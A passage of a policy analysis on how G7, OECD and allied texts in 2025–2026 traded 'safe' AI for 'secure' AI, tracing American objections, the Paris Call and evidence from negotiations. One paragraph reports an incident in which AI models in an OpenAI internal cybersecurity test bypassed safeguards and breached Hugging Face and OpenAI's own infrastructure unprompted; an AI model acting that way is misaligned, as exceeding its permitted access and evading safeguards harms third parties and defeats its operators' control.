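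Washington could also leave the OECD but has not done so. The White House's January memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies to leave. Several deal with digital policy, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The OECD is not on the list, although Trump's review was continuing.

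### New OECD work on AI

Nineteen days after that memorandum, two OECD committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). This voluntary guidance advises multinational companies on how to find and deal with harm that their AI may cause. It applies to suppliers of data, chips and finance as well as to developers and users of AI systems. It recommends that companies make responsible conduct part of their policies, look for actual and potential harms, prevent or reduce them, check the results, report on what they did, and help remedy harm.

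This guidance is more useful on safety language than the chairs' statements, because the United States is a member of both committees and OECD committees normally work by consensus. The guidance includes practical examples under the heading "Security, safety and robustness". It defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, whereas many companies would count only the risk to themselves. Its front matter and notes contain no American reservation.

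The OECD's guidance on responsible AI also argues nearly the opposite of what Kratsios argues about fear. "Far from hindering innovation, responsible AI can actually accelerate growth", it argues, because customers and investors trust companies that deal with harm early. It draws in part on the 2023 version of NIST's guide to AI risk, which the White House wants changed. According to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the OECD released the guidance at the New Delhi summit, where Kratsios criticised the focus on safety.

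American acquiescence here is limited evidence of the administration's stance, because committee officials, not ministers, approved the guidance, and it commits governments to very little. American negotiators may also have weakened it before they agreed. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, expresses disappointment that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The United States is one possible cause of that gap, but business representatives also reviewed the text, and other governments may have preferred a shorter list.

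The OECD's other AI work has continued. It still runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. It also runs the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Canada and France started and that has since merged its work with the OECD's. On 2 June 2026, the day before the ministers met, the OECD presented a revised reporting framework and the first edition of a toolkit to help governments write AI policy. Japan, Costa Rica and the United Kingdom led the event with the OECD's science and technology directorate. Horii Iwao, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, called for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem in the opening remarks, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan had agreed a year earlier to drop "safe" from the G7 phrase, but it evidently had no objection of its own to the word.

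The United States still takes part in the OECD, though it is hard to tell how actively. A photograph published by USCIB (2026), an American business association, shows two State Department officials and one from the White House National Economic Council at the 2026 ministerial. Their attendance does not show what they said about AI. The Japanese account does not name the United States among the governments that led the AI event. In 2019, by contrast, the White House said it had "worked closely with OECD countries" throughout the drafting of the Principles.

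A new recommendation on AI would be a better test of the administration's stance on safety language than any of these texts, because its wording would need agreement from the start. In June 2025 the OECD was preparing one on AI in the labour market, as part of a programme that included "addressing the risks of artificial intelligence". The OECD's list of outcomes from the 2026 ministerial includes a new recommendation on quantum technologies but not the labour-market one, although the Council can adopt recommendations between ministerial meetings.

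## The G7 texts of 2026 and the return of risk as a security matter

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, had to find wording on AI that Washington would accept. The digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May, and the leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. The ministers kept the Kananaskis phrase, "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". But ministers and leaders both wrote more about the dangers of AI than the leaders had in 2025. When they discussed the dangers of the most capable models, they wrote mainly about security threats.

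### "Secure AI" as the first priority

The G7 ministers listed four priorities in their declaration. The first was to ensure that AI is "secure". The others were openness and adoption, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and a "safer and more secure" online space for minors.

On the first priority, the ministers recognised that AI systems carry risks from, for example, "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They used the word "risk" five times about AI in general and more often about children. The word appears only once in the whole Kananaskis statement. Lists of this kind usually include nuclear weapons, which the White House had named in its own AI plan, and it is not clear why the ministers left them out.

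The dangers the ministers named are close to those in the White House's plan, so American officials had little reason to resist them. They overlap with those in the 2023 Hiroshima code, which also covered self-copying models. In the 2026 passage, only "design flaws" clearly covers harm without an attacker. The term could include a medical chatbot's bad advice or an agent's escape from its operator's control, but the ministers gave no examples.

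They wrote that "taking a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks" is essential to sustaining trust, along with making sure that governments understand advanced AI and using technology to build resilience. They did not promise to prevent any of these harms. The phrase "pro-innovation approach" is poor evidence of who drafted the sentence. Although it sounds American, the British government used it in the title of a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

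The ministers' firmest commitment in the passage was to start discussions, involving the OECD and a network of government testing institutes, on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. Developers rate the dangers of their models on their own scales, so one company's "high" may not match another's. Comparable assessments would help with any kind of risk, including loss of control. The ministers also commended the revised reporting framework for the Hiroshima code and recognised it as a key platform for bringing approaches to risk assessment closer together.

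The ministers also restored the Apulia proviso that had disappeared in 2025, and in almost the same words: free flows of data must leave governments able to act in the public interest. The United States agreed to it, so not every omission in 2025 reflected a permanent American demand.

The 2024 ministers named disinformation as a risk of AI, but the word did not reappear in 2026. The 2026 ministers instead wrote about detecting synthetic content so that people cannot use it to "deceive and defraud". That wording covers both a fake video of a politician and a fake call from a bank, but avoids a term that the White House associates with censorship.

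The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a short notice published three days after the meeting, lists the four subjects of the commitments as AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's online safety. The ministers' own heading for the first was "Promoting Secure AI". The notice's wording may be only an official's shorthand, but it shows that someone in a government that had agreed the text took "secure AI" to mean "AI safety".

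### "Safe" returns for children

The words "safe", "safer" and "safety" occur eight times in the ministers' declaration, always in reference to minors online. The ministers also adopted separate principles on a "safer and more secure digital space for minors", published the same day (G7, 2026).

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), agreed at Evian, had stronger wording on AI than anything the group had agreed since 2024. The leaders recognised that chatbots can undermine children's well-being and safety. They called it important for providers to apply safety settings by default, including parental controls and age checks, "in a timely manner". They also supported "comprehensive risk-based approaches" and wanted online platforms to be "safe-by-design". They wrote that providers "must" detect and remove child sexual abuse material.

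This is safety language in the ordinary sense. It covers dangers from criminals, such as grooming and recruitment by gangs or violent extremists, and dangers from the products themselves, such as features that encourage compulsive use. Vance had said in Paris that the internet should be a safe place, and Trump's government accepted a text with a request that companies, many of them American, build safer products. The administration's resistance to the word "safe" therefore depended on what the word described.

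The call on minors also contains the summit's only agreed passage on shared evaluations of AI models. The leaders wrote that research benefits from "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The final phrase limits the passage to minors. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) omits that phrase and incorrectly presents the passage as an agreement to cooperate on AI in general. The leaders asked their ministers to review progress on protecting minors by the end of the year but set no comparable deadline for testing frontier models.

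### "Durable"

The ministers twice called for energy supplies that are "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable", a phrase they took from the G7's Energy and AI Work Plan of October 2025. In that plan, "durable" looked like a possible substitute for "sustainable", and the 2026 texts make this more likely.

The French title of the 2025 Paris summit statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), uses "durable" where the English has "sustainable". A French minister could therefore present the energy commitment at home as a commitment to sustainability. This was useful in a negotiation where American reservations had weakened the passage on data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*.

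The stray bracket after "affordable" closes the second use of this phrase, so the disputed words may have included "durable".

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) deals mainly with trade imbalances, savings and investment, which have little to do with energy policy. It uses "durable" six times, counting the title and a heading, and never uses "sustainable". Economic communiqués have long called for "strong, sustainable and balanced growth", a formula that the G20 adopted in 2009. In that formula, sustainable growth means growth that can continue without a crisis, and the term implies nothing about emissions. If a delegation objected to "sustainable" even in this context, it was objecting to the word itself.

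French drafting habits may also explain the wording, since France wrote the first drafts in 2026. But British, Canadian and American officials also read the English text before their leaders agreed to it, and the earlier Work Plan came from a Canadian presidency. Most likely, somebody disliked "sustainable" and "durable" suited the French, though there is no indication in the texts of who that was.

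### The institutes that lost "safety" from their names

The testing network that the ministers cited, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain and the United States set up the first institutes in late 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 ten countries and the EU pledged to create institutes and link them, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada then launched theirs, and the EU gave the role to its AI Office.

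The institutes test advanced models, often before release and with the developers' consent. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint assessments of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*.

Britain renamed its AI safety institute first, days after the Paris summit in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented as pro-innovation. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities, and Lutnick also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The international network of these institutes later took a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it, which let the G7 ministers cite it without putting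 "safety" into their passage on AI.

The Tech Policy Press article welcomed the British change of name. It argued that the institutes had always worked on concrete risks, and that the old name made people think they were mainly worried about existential risk. On that view, only the label changed, and testing of models for help with weapons and hacking does seem to have continued in both countries. However, the list of risks also became shorter. The article counts disinformation among the real risks the institutes faced, and the White House wants that subject removed from NIST's guide to AI risk.

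American pressure cannot fully explain the new vocabulary, because allies also use it with each other. In autumn 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 agreement, the Science of AI Safety Partnership, as a partnership on "AI security". In the announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the two governments promised common standards, more sharing of sensitive information, and regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models and how to test them. Much of that would have fitted under the old title. They may have chosen the new one partly with Washington in mind, but the word "security" also helps attract money and attention from defence and intelligence ministries.

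### Frontier models at Evian

None of the nine Evian statements is devoted to AI, and only one paragraph, in the growth statement, covers the most capable models. Citing the "rapid advancement" of these models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and potential risks, "including in the financial sector", and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

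The leaders used weak verbs and asked the companies only to take part in the discussions. They also did not repeat the phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy". In the growth statement, "safe" and "safety" refer only to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and social safety nets.

Still, the paragraph has had a practical result. In October the finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to run simulations of AI-driven attacks on the financial system, according to The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Officials will write the scenarios, may bring in private banks, and will use the results to update their response manuals. Few other G7 commitments on frontier AI have led to concrete plans so quickly.

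The summit's discussions went further than its written texts. The official theme of the leaders' working lunch with company heads on 17 June was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026), so the word "safe" was acceptable on an agenda that France set. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to propose an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI, but the meeting had no binding outcome.

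Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum where democracies could develop "some type of AI safety standards", with the United States in the lead. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* also quotes him as saying that standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models. OpenAI sells that access, so he had an interest in describing the talks this way. Trump told reporters that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that "we have to be careful with it".

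At the closing press conference, Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, described a platform through which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity and "security more broadly". He said the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would finalise it in September. His reasons for regulating frontier models were also mainly about security. He wanted to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten "our cyber security or our societies". European leaders could argue for more regulation than Washington wanted and still describe the danger in much the same terms.

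### The order to Anthropic

The leaders discussed all this five days after the United States had shown how much control it had over frontier AI. On 12 June the American government, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press, the order covered non-Americans inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer to comply, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American.

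Reporters and analysts disagree about the legal form of the measure. The Associated Press called it an order, and Axios wrote of "export controls". Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, described an executive order that kept the best American models from anyone connected to other G7 members. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, says only that Trump "told" Anthropic to block foreign nationals. The legal form matters because an executive order sets policy for the whole government, while an instruction to one company might be withdrawn informally. Kirton may have conflated the measure with a separate executive order on the oversight of advanced AI that Trump had recently signed.

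The government did not specify its national-security concern, but Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic developed it to help defenders, and the same ability is useful to attackers. If that was the concern, the order responded to a real danger of the kind the digital ministers had described two weeks earlier. It was still diplomatically odd, because it treated customers in Ottawa and Paris the same as customers in Beijing. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify".

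At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to the restricted models so they could strengthen their cyber defences. According to The Straits Times, the scheme could provide a way around the American restrictions. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that access was in both sides' interest and praised American moves to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

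These events put pressure on other G7 governments to speak of AI in American terms. A government that wants access to Mythos has a practical reason to present itself as a reliable security partner, and less reason to risk goodwill by insisting on the word "safe". But the order also shows that the administration took the risks seriously enough to interrupt a leading American company's business. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" sixteen months earlier, unless he never meant "safety" to include security.

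### The autumn talks

The September meeting that Macron had announced produced no agreement. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international organisation for AI safety, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026). France wanted a more modest high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents.

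The ministers met online on 20 October to discuss "AI security" and the protection of young people (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). That report's headline uses *anzen*, the everyday Japanese word for safety, although the official agenda uses the borrowed English word "security". Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the G7 had agreed to cooperate more closely because of concern over misuse and "unintended behavior", and to consider common methods of assessing risk. "Unintended behavior" is a danger that involves no attacker, and "safety" in Jiji's headline gives the impression that the old agenda had returned.

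The meeting ended with only a chair's statement, which mentioned the high-level group merely as an option to consider. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, explained why to the French Senate in early November. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying a Politico Europe report, says the United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. Le Hénanff regretted this and hoped to resume talks in December.

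An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French proposal was vaguely defined and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. This is the clearest American refusal of the year, and both sides confirmed it. As reported, the official objected to a new international body but did not dispute that somebody should test the models or that deployment should be safe.

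An incident in July had made the French proposal more pressing. To Pontiki, a Greek newspaper that also carried the Politico story, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its models had bypassed safeguards during an internal cybersecurity test and breached both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Security was breached, but nobody had ordered the attack, so the incident was a matter of both safety and security. A policy that covers only malicious people would miss its cause.

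### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies adopted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

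The signatories covered much more than the G7 ministers had in May. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a common repository. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent testers and keep the means to shut down their systems. Governments agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

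The Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that the Call contained what was needed but would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

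Washington does not appear to have said why it stayed out. The closest thing to a reason is the White House's complaint about bureaucracy, reported days earlier. That complaint would also apply here, because the signatories said they would study a new mechanism for international cooperation, and the participants agreed that the world needs an international governance framework for AI security risks. Kratsios had rejected that idea at the UN and in New Delhi. Concern about a heavy burden on American companies is a less convincing explanation, since three of the largest signed.

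The absence of an American signature also means less because only France and Canada signed among the G7 countries. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. Global News lists Japan among the endorsers, perhaps because it attended, but Stanciuc and BetaKit both name six countries without it. Britain's signature was also missing from the Paris statement of 2025, which Britain and the United States both declined to sign.

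Six days later the United States signed a declaration of its own design, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It aims to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI and to reduce dependence on untrusted suppliers, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Britain and Japan were among the nine partners. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, so the administration evidently accepts some international bureaucracy when it leads the effort and the subject is economic security. The State Department also wrote of "the SI era", because Trump had told federal agencies in the autumn to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Negotiators of any new joint text with the United States may now have to agree on what to call the technology as well as on safety language.

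### Safety by another name, or only part of it

One reading of 2026 is that governments returned to safety under a different name. The testing institutes still test models, ministers want comparable risk assessments, and Britain's summary used the term "AI safety". At home, the administration set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release. Kirton argued on the eve of the leaders' lunch that Washington now knew it needed some regulation of AI. Another reading is that governments returned only to the part of safety that concerns national security. The table compares the dangers in the main texts.

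| Text | Dangers from attackers | Dangers without an attacker | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Weapons, offensive hacking | Models that copy themselves or train others | Agreed |
| Ministers' declaration, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse | "Design flaws"; chatbots' effects on minors | Agreed |
| Evian growth statement, June 2026 | Cybersecurity and frontier models | "Implications for productivity and labour markets" | Agreed |
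| Evian call on minors, June 2026 | Grooming, abuse images, recruitment by extremists | Compulsive use; chatbots' effects on well-being | Agreed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Loss of control | Did not sign |

The narrower reading fits the agreed wording on frontier models better. In both G7 texts that deal with these models, the specific dangers are attacks or economic effects, and loss of control appears only in the Paris Call. In the texts on children, however, the United States accepted safety language, with commitments about harm from the product itself, so "only national security" is too simple a description of its position.

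The broader reading fits American conduct better than it fits the G7 texts. Testing models before release will sometimes reveal failures that involve no attacker, whatever the government calls the programme. After a trip to Asia in November, Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This limit on what AI systems may do by themselves reflects concern about control as much as about enemies. The agreement suggests that the administration is willing to discuss control, though it preferred to do so bilaterally.

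The White House's request that the other members wait for the American assessment is similarly ambiguous. It may have been a polite refusal, or the administration may want to finish its own work before it agrees to anything shared. If France resumes the talks in December, it will have only a few weeks before the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and American officials begin writing the first drafts.

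## Who changed the wording: accounts from the negotiations

A finished consensus text does not record who asked for a change, so evidence of who did depends on what people close to the talks have told reporters and parliaments. An anonymous official may know as much as a minister who speaks on the record, but can shade the story without having to answer for it. A leaked draft shows the wording on one day but not the reason for it. The rest is inference from texts, timing and conduct.

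Even a reliable account may not explain why a word was dropped. American negotiators may have demanded its removal, a drafter may have left it out expecting them to object, or the other governments may have wanted the change themselves.

### The environment passage of May 2026

The best-documented American objection concerned the environment. France wanted the G7 digital ministers to address the environmental footprint of digital technology at their meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Direction générale des Entreprises' press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique*, listed growing pressure on natural resources as one reason for countries to work together.

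According to E&E News, unnamed French officials told reporters two days before the meeting that the United States refused to commit itself on the subject and was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players". Boursorama's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026), an AFP report, cites the French finance ministry, without naming an official, as saying that even the name of the theme, "environmental impact of digital technology", had been a "red line" for the Americans.

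The theme's later names support the ministry's account. It was called "resilience and sustainability" by late May and "resilience and resource efficiency" in the declaration. The word "environmental" does not appear in the G7 declaration, and "sustainable" appears only in the name of the AI hub for Africa.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, then confirmed the disagreement at the closing press conference, where she acknowledged that France would have liked to go further on data centres, according to Agence Europe. She said the United States had agreed that the subject needed discussion, which it had not accepted when the talks began. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* also quotes her conceding that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect "very precise, robust actions from the United States".

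EFE's *El G7 fija como prioridad internacional la seguridad de los menores* reported that Michael Kratsios represented Washington and that Le Hénanff called him positive and constructive. She attributed the shift in the American position to persistent discussion, and declined to discuss American opposition to environmental limits on building data centres.

Le Hénanff's admission that France wanted more is credible, because a host minister has every reason to present her meeting as a success. Her claim that the Americans had taken "a huge step" is less credible, because Trump and the other leaders had already promised at Kananaskis, a year earlier, to address the strain that AI puts on energy grids and to preserve natural resources. Either the American position had hardened since then, or Le Hénanff was thinking of effects beyond energy, or she was making the best of a modest result.

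According to Boursorama, France planned to publish the document on sustainability in the presidency's name alone if some members did not sign it. In their declaration, the ministers wrote of "our Vision" on open AI and supported a "Common G7 Set of Principles" on minors, but on resource efficiency they only "note the French Presidency's efforts" to compile an overview of good practice. They also only "note" a French survey of ways to measure the energy that AI models use. All seven governments could therefore sign the declaration without endorsing either paper.

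The agreed words also changed in translation. Agence Europe's English report, translated from the French, quotes the ministers as wanting "safe" and "sustainable" energy where the official English text has "secure" and "durable".

### The stray brackets

The declaration has two stray closing brackets, after "resilience" and "affordable". Both are in one sentence of the energy passage, where the ministers expect innovation to make energy systems more reliable and call for investment in them. The surrounding sentences largely repeat the Kananaskis text, so this sentence was probably among the few pieces of new wording that negotiators had to settle.

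The brackets are in both the copy that Japan's communications ministry published and the G7 text on the University of Toronto's website, which credits the French economy ministry, so the slip was almost certainly in the official document. The declaration has no other such brackets, and these two are in the passage that French officials had called the hardest to agree on.

The brackets are still weak evidence about Washington's position. Without the opening brackets, nobody can tell whether the dispute concerned a word, a clause or the whole sentence. Negotiators also bracket words while they wait for approval from their capital, so a bracket need not mark an objection. It is also unclear whether the Americans were the ones objecting. The White House likes the words "resilience" and "affordable", and the ministers wrote just before this that AI will strain the grids "at current energy production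 levels", which implies that producing more energy is the answer. An American delegation could have proposed the sentence and a European one could have bracketed it.

The brackets confirm that negotiators were still bargaining over energy at a late stage and that nobody proofread the text properly. Le Hénanff's remarks are much better evidence of who was on which side.

### Kananaskis: a leaked draft and no witness

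No participant or reporter appears to have published an account of an American request to remove "safe" or "safety" from the Kananaskis statement.

The closest thing to an account from the negotiations is a draft that Politico saw during the summit. In *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion*, Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst quoted its main sentence, which already called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". The sentence in the final G7 statement differs by one comma. They wrote that the leaders had avoided overly strong language on safety, and recalled Vance's speech in Paris and an American call to pause the EU's AI Act. They did not report any argument over the wording.

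"Safe" was already missing from the draft before the leaders discussed the text, which is normal because officials settle most of the wording in advance. The Canadian presidency's first draft would be far more useful. If it contained "safe" and the word disappeared after American comments, that would be good evidence that the United States demanded the change. If Canada never wrote the word, it either expected American objections or preferred to leave the word out.

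The lack of a leak is slight evidence against a serious fight over the word, since officials at Kananaskis willingly briefed reporters about American resistance over the war in Ukraine. But few reporters would have asked about an adjective in a statement on AI. A quiet request, made by email in May and accepted without protest, would probably never have reached the press.

### The Ukraine statement that never appeared

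On the last day of the summit, a Canadian official told reporters on condition of anonymity that Canada had dropped plans for a strong G7 statement on Ukraine. Ljunggren of Reuters reported that the United States had wanted to weaken the draft and that Canada thought this would be unfair to Ukraine.

Nardi (2025), in *G7 statement supporting Ukraine kiboshed after U.S. demand to 'water down' language*, gave the fullest account. Six members had agreed on "strong language" and showed it to the Americans on the Saturday before the summit. The Americans would sign only if the others weakened it significantly, and the six refused. An official could not specify which words were at issue. The Canadian Press report in Burnaby Now, *G7 leaders sign joint statements on six subjects* (2025), adds that Washington wanted weaker language because it was trying to negotiate a ceasefire with Russia.

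CBC News' *Carney's office retracts claim U.S. wanted to water down language on Ukraine* (2025) reported that Carney's office withdrew the claim the same day. His director of media relations, Emily Williams, said on the record that nobody had ever planned such a statement, according to StratNews Global's *Zelenskyy Departs G7 Summit With Canada Aid, Says Diplomacy In Crisis*. Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni also said leaders had not expected one.

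Carney told reporters that there had been "no problem at all", according to the G7 Research Group's transcript, *PM Mark Carney Speaks with Reporters at G7 Summit* (2025). He said that Trump and the other leaders had agreed on the exact words about Ukraine in Carney's chair's summary. But when a reporter asked whether the American delegation had pushed to weaken a joint declaration, Carney replied that he dealt with Trump, not the delegations. He also acknowledged that some members, "Canada included", would have gone further than the summary.

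The on-record account is not obviously more reliable than the anonymous one. The day before, Carney and Trump had agreed to aim for a trade deal within thirty days, which gave Canada a strong reason not to embarrass the White House. The anonymous official also had a reason to blame the Americans, since doing so explained why the host had no statement. But the official gave a date, a sequence of events and a count of countries, while Carney avoided the question in one of his answers.

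*G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine*, in The Hill Times, gives another account. A Canadian official told the paper that nobody had drafted a joint statement because it did not seem feasible to find detailed language that every member would accept. If that is right, the Americans never had to reject anything. In either version, there was no joint statement because of their known position.

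The United States had reportedly objected to particular words about the war in Ukraine before. In February 2025 the Financial Times cited Western officials who said the United States opposed calling Russia the aggressor in a G7 statement for the invasion's third anniversary. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US objects to Russia being labelled aggressor in G7 statement on Ukraine* (2025), the United States also wanted "Ukrainian conflict" in place of "war". The G7 had condemned Russian aggression in each of its three previous anniversary statements. This is the closest reported parallel to the loss of "safe" because in both cases one government reportedly no longer wanted an established phrase, though both accounts rest on anonymous sources.

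According to the official, the other six preferred no statement on Ukraine to a weak one. If American negotiators did ask them to give up "safe" in the AI statement, they must have chosen a weaker text over none, presumably because they cared more about having a text on adoption that they mostly liked than about one adjective.

### Drafting with Washington in mind

NATO is the clearest example of officials changing their wording before anyone asked. Two months before Kananaskis, Roussi (2025) reported in *NATO downplays climate, gender language to appease Trump* that the alliance's staff were softening language on climate, gender and diversity "as a precaution". The account came from three unnamed people familiar with the matter. NATO committees and working groups were rephrasing passages on climate and on women and security in terms they thought Washington would find more acceptable. One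 official explained that "everyone sees on the news where the Trump admin stands".

Six of the seven G7 countries belong to NATO, so their foreign and defence ministries would have known about this habit. That does not prove that Canadian officials did the same when they wrote about AI. NATO staff also had more to fear, since the alliance depends on American military power, whereas the G7 has no budget that Washington could cut. But Canada had its own reason for caution, because it was in a tariff dispute with the United States.

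The International Energy Agency (IEA) advised Canada on the energy part of the AI statement. In April 2025, Mathiesen, Schonhardt and colleagues reported in *Trump officials pressure world's top energy agency to drop climate mission* that American officials had pushed the agency in closed meetings to stop promoting the shift to clean power and net-zero emissions, according to two people briefed on the discussions. Tommy Joyce of the US Energy Department wanted the agency to go "back to basics", and European officials resisted.

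In February 2026, ministers of the International Energy Agency (IEA) met without issuing their customary joint declaration. *A Quiet Climate Retreat At IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the summary released instead mentioned climate change only twice. This weakens the idea that the Kananaskis energy passage had a source independent of Washington, because the IEA was advising Canada while the United States, its largest member, was pressing it to drop its climate work.

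### What the other governments wanted

Several governments had their own reasons for turning from safety to growth. Canada's official summary of the Kananaskis summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) describes the AI agreement as being about "adopting, powering, and sharing" the technology. Kirton says Canada "designed and delivered" the summit and calls the move away from AI's risks deliberate, with Trump again "fully on board". That is an analyst's reading, but it fits the work Canada had commissioned on small firms.

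France had already moved the AI summits away from safety, and Haeck and colleagues saw the same emphasis on adoption at Paris and Kananaskis. But the Paris statement kept the word "safe", so France's shift toward opportunity did not require new wording.

France had also returned to the subject of safety by autumn 2026. After the Americans declined to join its proposed G7 testing group, Le Hénanff told the French Senate that France would go ahead with other Europeans, according to To Pontiki. She planned to use INESIA, the French institute that evaluates AI models.

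Britain is the best example of an ally that changed its wording on its own initiative, since it renamed its AI Safety Institute four months before the Kananaskis summit. But it did so days after it and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, so a wish to stay close to Washington may have played a part.

The European Union was reconsidering AI regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* noted in June 2025 that the EU had withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive and was considering delaying parts of its AI Act. This shift was less independent than it looks, since Washington had been calling for a pause. A delay also affects when companies must comply, and the EU could have postponed every deadline in the Act while still calling for "safe" AI.

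*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) treats the Kananaskis statement as a sign of a broader shift away from safety in international talks on AI. That shift is a convincing explanation for the statement's subject matter. The leaders would probably have written about adoption in 2025 even under a different American president, because Canada wanted it and nobody had much reason to refuse.

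It is less convincing as an explanation of why the word "safe" is missing. G7 ministers had already called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy adoption" in 2024, and a Japanese minister was still using those adjectives at the OECD in June 2026. There is little sign that any ally except Britain had tired of the word "safe".

### How strong the case is for each kind of wording

The table sorts the evidence by subject and kind. It includes the earlier, anonymously sourced reports on the 2025 Paris statement.

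| Wording | On the record | Anonymous sources | Leaked draft | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Le Hénanff on the talks of May 2026 | French officials on the same talks; people briefed on the IEA's meetings | None | Successive names of the theme; stray brackets |
| Inclusion and gender | None | Reports that Washington opposed "inclusive" in Paris; sources on NATO's drafting | None | Words that Canada used alone but the ministers jointly did not |
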